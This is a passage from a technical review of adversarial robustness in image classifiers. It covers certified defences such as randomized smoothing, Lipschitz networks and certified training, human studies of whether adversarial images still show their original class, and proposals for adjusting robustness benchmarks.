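The certificate applies to g, the classifier that averages over noise. The network f may still mislabel an image very close to the certified one, so a developer who certifies g but deploys f has no guarantee.

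Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the tester estimates it from random samples and accepts a stated probability that the certificate is wrong. With 100,000 samples and a 0.1% chance of error, the tester can conclude only that p_A is at least 0.99993, even if f returns A every time. This limits the radius to 0.95 when σ is 0.25. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify.

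On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at an L2 radius of 0.5, with 67% clean accuracy. At a radius of 1, they certified 37%, with 57% clean accuracy. For CIFAR-10, *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) lists their certified accuracy as 61% at a radius of 0.25 and 22% at 1. These certificates guarantee little under the usual L∞ limit, which allows changes with an L2 length of up to 1.74.

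The radius is also conservative because it is calculated for the worst network consistent with the probabilities. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) estimates that accounting for how fast a network's output can change would bring certified accuracy closer to accuracy under PGD.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, and Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, both trained networks for certification with help from a PGD-trained network of the same seven-layer design. They report accuracy under AutoAttack and certified accuracy at the same L∞ limits:

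| Limit | Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | De Palma, PGD-trained | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | De Palma, trained for certification | 81.6% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| 2/255 | Melis and colleagues, PGD-trained | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | Melis and colleagues, trained for certification | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| 8/255 | De Palma, PGD-trained | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
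| 8/255 | De Palma, trained for certification | 55.2% | 36.4% | 35.1% |
| 8/255 | Melis and colleagues, PGD-trained | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | Melis and colleagues, trained for certification | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

At 8/255, the robust accuracy of the last network must lie between 35.8% and 36.7%. For the PGD-trained network above it, robust accuracy could be almost anything up to 42.0%. A zero means that the verifier either found a counterexample or ran out of time on every image tested, so the network may still be robust on some of them. The zeros also come from small samples. De Palma tested the PGD-trained networks on 500 images, and Melis and colleagues tried only ten, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each.

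In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, a specialised design called SortNet has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255, 40.39%. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) raised SortNet's figure to 41.78% by adding generated training images. The leading network on RobustBench has 73.71% accuracy under attack at the same limit. The 32-point gap probably reflects both a real difference in robustness and the weakness of current proofs, but nobody can yet say how much each contributes.

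Progress at 8/255 has been slow. Gowal and colleagues already reached 32.0% certified accuracy in 2018, and Kaulen and colleagues found that early methods like theirs, when well tuned, still offer some of the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy. Newer methods have improved more at 2/255, where Melis and colleagues reached 65.1%, compared with 56.0% for IBP training.

Certified accuracies under L2 limits look much higher. The best come from Lipschitz networks, whose design limits how fast the logits can change as the image changes. If the logits move by at most L for each unit of L2 change, the label can't change within a distance of

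( largest logit − second-largest logit ) / ( √2 · L )

With L = 1 and top logits of 2.0 and 1.5, that distance is 0.35. Calculating it takes one ordinary pass through the network. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and certified accuracy of 81.7% at an L2 limit of 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255.

However, these limits are small. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 change of 36/255 moves each colour value by less than one brightness level. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) describes a network with 70.6% certified accuracy at that L2 limit but 21.0% accuracy under an L∞ attack at 8/255.

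### Training for certification and its cost

PGD training lowers the loss at the points the attack finds, but it does nothing to keep the neurons' ranges narrow. With wide ranges, many ReLUs could be either active or inactive, which leaves too many cases for the verifier to check. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and ease of certification are separate properties. For example, a linear classifier is trivial to certify even if its boundary passes very close to every image.

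PGD training doesn't always make proofs harder. In the small MNIST study, Reluplex finished more than twice as many problems for the PGD-trained network as for the ordinary one. Carlini and colleagues checked whether fewer ReLUs in the PGD-trained network changed state between an image and its adversarial example, but found no significant difference.

Certified training makes the bounds part of the training loss:

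1. Calculate the range of each logit over the whole permitted region around an image.
2. Take the lowest possible logit for the correct class and the highest for every other class.
3. Compute the loss from these worst-case logits and update the weights to reduce it.

PGD gives a lower bound on the worst loss within the limit, while this method gives an upper bound. Training then pushes the network towards weights for which the interval bounds are tight. Tighter kinds of bound usually train worse networks than intervals do, apparently because they make the loss harder to optimise. Recent methods combine both losses:

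(1 − α) · PGD loss + α · interval loss

Melis and colleagues' version replaces the PGD term's fixed labels with the predictions of a PGD-trained network. When they lowered α, clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply.

The loss in clean accuracy from training for certification depends heavily on the limit. In the table, networks trained this way score 7 to 9 points below their PGD-trained counterparts on clean images at 2/255, and 20 to 23 points below at 8/255. PGD training also lowers clean accuracy, so the total loss is larger. On MNIST at a limit of 0.3, the difference between the two kinds of training was only 0.6 points.

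Better tuning can reduce the loss of clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues raised the clean accuracy of one older method by nearly six points at 2/255. But they found that researchers commonly choose the training settings that score best on the test images. When they chose settings using held-out training images instead, the combinations of clean and certified accuracy were always worse. Each proof still holds for its own image, but certified accuracy on new images is probably somewhat lower than the published figures.

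## Human judgments of adversarial images

Benchmarks score an attacked image against the original image's label, so a classifier that answers "dog" is marked wrong even if the attack has made a horse look like a dog. Whether this happens often enough to matter depends on what people see in the attacked images for which the best networks are marked wrong.

### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues came to this question by asking how far larger networks and more data could raise accuracy under attack. They trained eight CIFAR-10 networks, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss on attacked test images from the size of the network and of its training set:

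L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. For perfect synthetic images, the fit gave A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23.

Because the exponents are small, halving the first term takes a network about 18 times larger, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end graphics cards. Their best network, the leaderboard's top entry, had used a little over 10²¹ operations.

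To convert loss into accuracy, they fitted a straight line to the results of their trained networks:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

At a loss of 0.48, the ceiling is 90%. With images from the best generator, the remaining loss is about 0.56 and the ceiling is about 84%.

The scaling laws were useful within the range of the data. They suggested that the previous leading network was too large for the computation used to train it. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same computation, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network, which had 267 million weights.

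The 90% ceiling is much less certain, because it lies far outside that range. No network in the study did much better than 75% accuracy, which corresponds to a loss of 0.68 on the fitted line. A second formula, which treats image quality differently, predicts a minimum loss of 0.52 and so a ceiling of about 87%. Both formulas describe only one family of networks and one training method, so a better method could have a higher ceiling.

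### Labelling the images that defeated the network

Under AutoAttack, the best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, for an accuracy of 73.71%. Three members of the research team labelled all of these attacked images and marked each answer as low or high confidence. They also labelled the clean versions, while GPT-4 labelled only the attacked ones.

The three people gave the original label for about 64% of the attacked images on average, and GPT-4 did so for 44%. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, for example by seeing a dog in an image labeled "horse". The other invalid images showed no clear object.

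| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The rule requires a second correct answer, or a confident one, because people often guess correctly even when they can't see the object well. But some images still pass on lucky guesses. Suppose an attack leaves only a vague four-legged shape, and each rater picks at random among cat, dog and deer. If the original label is one of these three, there is a 41% chance that at least two of the four raters will choose it, which makes the image count as valid.

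The rule can also be wrong in the other direction. It doesn't use the labels that people gave the clean versions, so an image that was unrecognisable before the attack also counts as invalid. Average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones. If this means percentage points, people labelled about 89% of the clean versions correctly, and about three of the 9.5 points of human error in the table would exist without any attack.

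### What the human estimate assumes

Nobody labelled the other 7,371 images, on which the network had withstood AutoAttack, but Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would label them all correctly. Adding the roughly 1,675 harder images that an average person labelled correctly gives the estimate of 90.46%, which they describe as an upper bound.

People make mistakes even on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, which are small and often blurry. In *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (Ho-Phuoc, 2018), 60 students labelled the test set with an average accuracy of 93.91%, with six students for each image and no time limit. The 7,371 images are probably easier than average, because the network labelled them correctly even under attack. But if people labelled 96% of them correctly, the overall estimate would fall to about 87.5%.

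As Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge, the estimate also doesn't measure human robustness. AutoAttack searched for changes that would fool the network, and a search aimed at human vision might find more damaging ones. This weakens the apparent agreement between the human estimate and the scaling law, which both came out near 90%. The human estimate comes from images that fooled an existing network, while the scaling law concerns attacks on a hypothetical future one. AutoAttack would produce different images for a more robust network, and people might find those easier or harder to classify.

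The choice of raters is another weakness. All three belonged to the team running the study and knew from the labelling page that the images had been perturbed. The page also displayed running scores for their accuracy and their agreement with the network. Raters who know that an image has been perturbed may distrust the obvious answer or look harder for the hidden one, so the bias could go either way. Outside raters who saw attacked and clean images in random order, without knowing which was which, would give more reliable labels. The team put some of the images in an online quiz so that others could test the estimate.

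### Other tests of small changes

Addepalli and colleagues follow the convention that changes of up to 8/255 are invisible in CIFAR-10 images, but this may not hold for larger photographs. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which people tried to spot attacked pictures of birds, with 8/255 as the example of a highly perturbed image. Noticing a change does not necessarily mean that a person sees a different kind of object.

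The closest thing to a replication of the CIFAR-10 study is an informal test described in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025). Fort showed a lecture audience two attacked CIFAR-100 images, altered by no more than 8/255, with a short list of possible classes. Most of the audience agreed with the network, which had classified a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. This shows that the effect can occur within the usual limit, but two selected images can't show how common it is. Fort also co-designed the defence under attack, and so had an interest in concluding that its failures were reasonable.

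Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, ran a larger study with outside raters, but mostly tested larger changes to the images. They recruited 399 people and used the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues. One group saw unaltered images, another saw ordinary adversarial examples, and a third saw images designed to mislead people as well as the network. Changing about 4% of a digit's pixels reduced people's accuracy to 3%. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the study also found that L∞ changes of 25/255 on CIFAR-10, about three times the usual limit, could reliably fool people.

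Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether an attack's effect on human judgments depends on which network it targets. They used PGD with an L2 limit to alter photographs from nine broad ImageNet classes, such as dog, bird and crab. Some attacks targeted an ordinary ResNet-50, and others targeted adversarially trained versions. The 119 participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and then chose one of the nine classes.

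At an L2 limit of 30, images made against the ordinary network barely affected people's answers. Images made against a network adversarially trained at a limit of 3 led people to choose a different class from the original about 90% of the time. When attacks aimed for a particular class, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target class, within the same limit, had almost no effect.

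The effect was similar for viewing times between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds, so brief exposure doesn't seem to explain the result. People with unlimited time to study an image might still do better.

These changes were much larger than those in standard benchmarks. Each image had 150,528 colour values, so a change with an L2 length of 30, spread evenly, shifts every value by about 20/255. Under the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255, the L2 length can be at most 6.1. The 90% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many benchmark images are invalid.

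Adversarial examples made for a network trained at a limit of 3 affected people more than those made for a network trained at a limit of 1, but training at 10 brought no further increase. Attacks on a robust network have to change features that the network still relies on, and people apparently rely on some of the same ones. This supports Bartoldson and colleagues' view that invalid images become a larger problem as networks improve. The share of invalid images therefore depends on the network, and the figure of 727 can't be treated as a property of CIFAR-10 or of the limit of 8/255.

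### Digits that changed while the network's answer did not

In the CIFAR-10 study, scoring against the label inherited from the original image could make a network look worse than it was. The MNIST experiment by Tramèr and colleagues showed the opposite error, in which people see a new digit but the network's answer counts as correct if it matches the old label.

Their program took a digit and searched the dataset for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then altered the original towards that image within an L∞ limit. The test also included the 50 digits that a researcher had redrawn by hand. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the raters agreed on the same new label:

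| L∞ limit | Success rate, altered by program | Success rate, altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The raters were reliable. All of them agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on each of the other two.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested several networks on the altered images that people read as a different digit. At a limit of 0.3, an ordinary network gave people's new label 33% of the time, while a network trained with PGD at the same limit never did. At 0.4, the ordinary network gave the new label 51% of the time and the PGD-trained network 16%, though the latter had not trained on changes that large.

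Networks trained to resist larger changes agreed with people less often. On digits altered by 0.3 or more, even a network trained to resist changes of up to 0.2 agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did. Rotating and shifting images during training improved agreement, but networks trained to resist large changes still did worse than the ordinary one.

On the 100 digits that the program altered at a limit of 0.4, the output of the network with 87% certified accuracy at that limit matched the original label 96% of the time but the label people gave only 63% of the time. In a benchmark, the 96% would look like excellent robustness.

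These alterations were designed to change what people see, so the success rates don't measure how often PGD or AutoAttack would do so by accident. The MNIST limits are also far larger than 8/255. The experiment does show that checking only a network's failures, as the CIFAR-10 study did, can miss errors in the score.

### Images on which robust networks disagree

If robust networks saw categories as people do, one of them could stand in for human raters. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested the resemblance with images that split the networks' opinions:

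1. Take two of four ImageNet classifiers, all trained to resist L∞ changes of up to 4/255.
2. Assign each a different class, such as "lion" and "container ship".
3. Search the inputs of BigGAN, an image-generating network, for a picture that each classifier confidently puts in its assigned class.
4. Ask people which of the two classes fits the picture better.

The search produced 1,008 images, and each of the 60 participants judged 168 of them, so ten people saw each image. Each of the four classifiers matched people's answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on images made to have it disagree with another network. The majority answer of the other participants matched an individual's answer 85% to 87% of the time.

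The near-chance result partly follows from the design. The two classifiers always give different answers, so whichever class a person picks, exactly one of them is right. Since each classifier appeared in the same number of images, the average across all four had to be 50%.

But the design didn't force each classifier to score close to 50%. If one of them had matched people 86% of the time, the other three would have averaged 38%. Reznik and colleagues checked this with simulated participants whose answers followed one classifier's probabilities, and that classifier scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. So the real result shows that none of the four was much closer to people than the others, but the average of 50% doesn't measure how far robust networks in general are from human judgment.

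A better measure comes from 17 other robust networks on RobustBench that were not used to make the images. Their answers matched those of individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, ranging from 60.7% to 73.2%. Two participants gave the same answer 81.3% of the time. With only two possible answers, random guessing would match 50% of the time, so the networks matched people more often than chance, but considerably less often than people matched each other.

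The images may still be unusually hard for these 17 networks. The networks were trained on the same dataset as the four that guided the search, with similar methods, and a picture that misleads one robust network may mislead others. All the networks were adversarially trained, so the study can't show whether adversarial training brings a network closer to human judgment or further from it. Among the 17, higher accuracy under PGD was not associated with better agreement with people.

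These results don't lower the networks' robust accuracy, which is measured on small changes to test photographs. The pictures here came from a generator that didn't have to stay near any photograph. A classifier could be correct throughout the permitted region around every test image and still disagree with people about a strange picture outside those regions. But the result is evidence against treating robust accuracy as a measure of human-like vision. It is compatible with the findings of Gaziv and colleagues, because a network can share enough features with human vision for its adversarial examples to affect people, while still drawing many category boundaries differently.

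### Removing invalid images from benchmarks

Bartoldson and colleagues propose that people identify the invalid images and that benchmarks leave them out, because a network that sees as well as people do should be able to get a perfect score. They also found a doubtful image in training, a "horse" produced by a 10-step PGD attack that looked partly like a dog. Removing such images from training might help too, though they didn't test this.

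The adjusted score of 79.49% is biased upward, however, because the adjustment removes 727 images from the network's errors and none from its correct answers. Some of the 7,371 images counted as correct might also have lost their original class while the network kept the old label, as happened with the MNIST digits. Scoring by what people see would instead count the roughly 280 images on which most people agreed with the network as correct, and exclude only the images without a clear object. That gives about 80%, again without any check of the 7,371.

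Using one list of invalid images for every network would be unfair, because it would favor the network whose failures people examined to make the list. Suppose a second network also has 73.71% accuracy but fails on only 400 of the 727 listed images. Removing the list takes away 327 of its correct answers, so its adjusted accuracy is 76.0%, compared with 79.5% for the network that produced the list.

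A fair version would need new human labels for every network, which is slow and leaves room for judgment about doubtful cases. Developers would have an incentive to excuse their own network's mistakes. Automatic judges are not yet an obvious substitute. GPT-4 recognised far fewer of the attacked images than people did, and the robust networks in the study by Reznik and colleagues differed from people too often. But GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one might do much better.

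A fixed limit is useful because anyone can check whether an attack obeyed it. Fort describes a published attack that had seemed to reduce the accuracy of his defence to almost zero at 8/255. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, but it applied the limit to the change from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. Fort found the error by measuring the images, and the attack's designers agreed. With the limit enforced, he measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100, using a stronger version of the defence. If the rule had been that people must still recognise the object, the two sides could have argued over every image.

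Benchmarks could keep the mechanical score for ranking networks and report a human estimate beside it. For the network that Bartoldson and colleagues tested, having people label a random sample of 500 failures would be enough to estimate the share that are invalid to within about four percentage points, and the adjusted accuracy to within about one. A second sample, drawn from the attacked images that the network labelled correctly, would show how often it gets credit for a label that people would no longer give.
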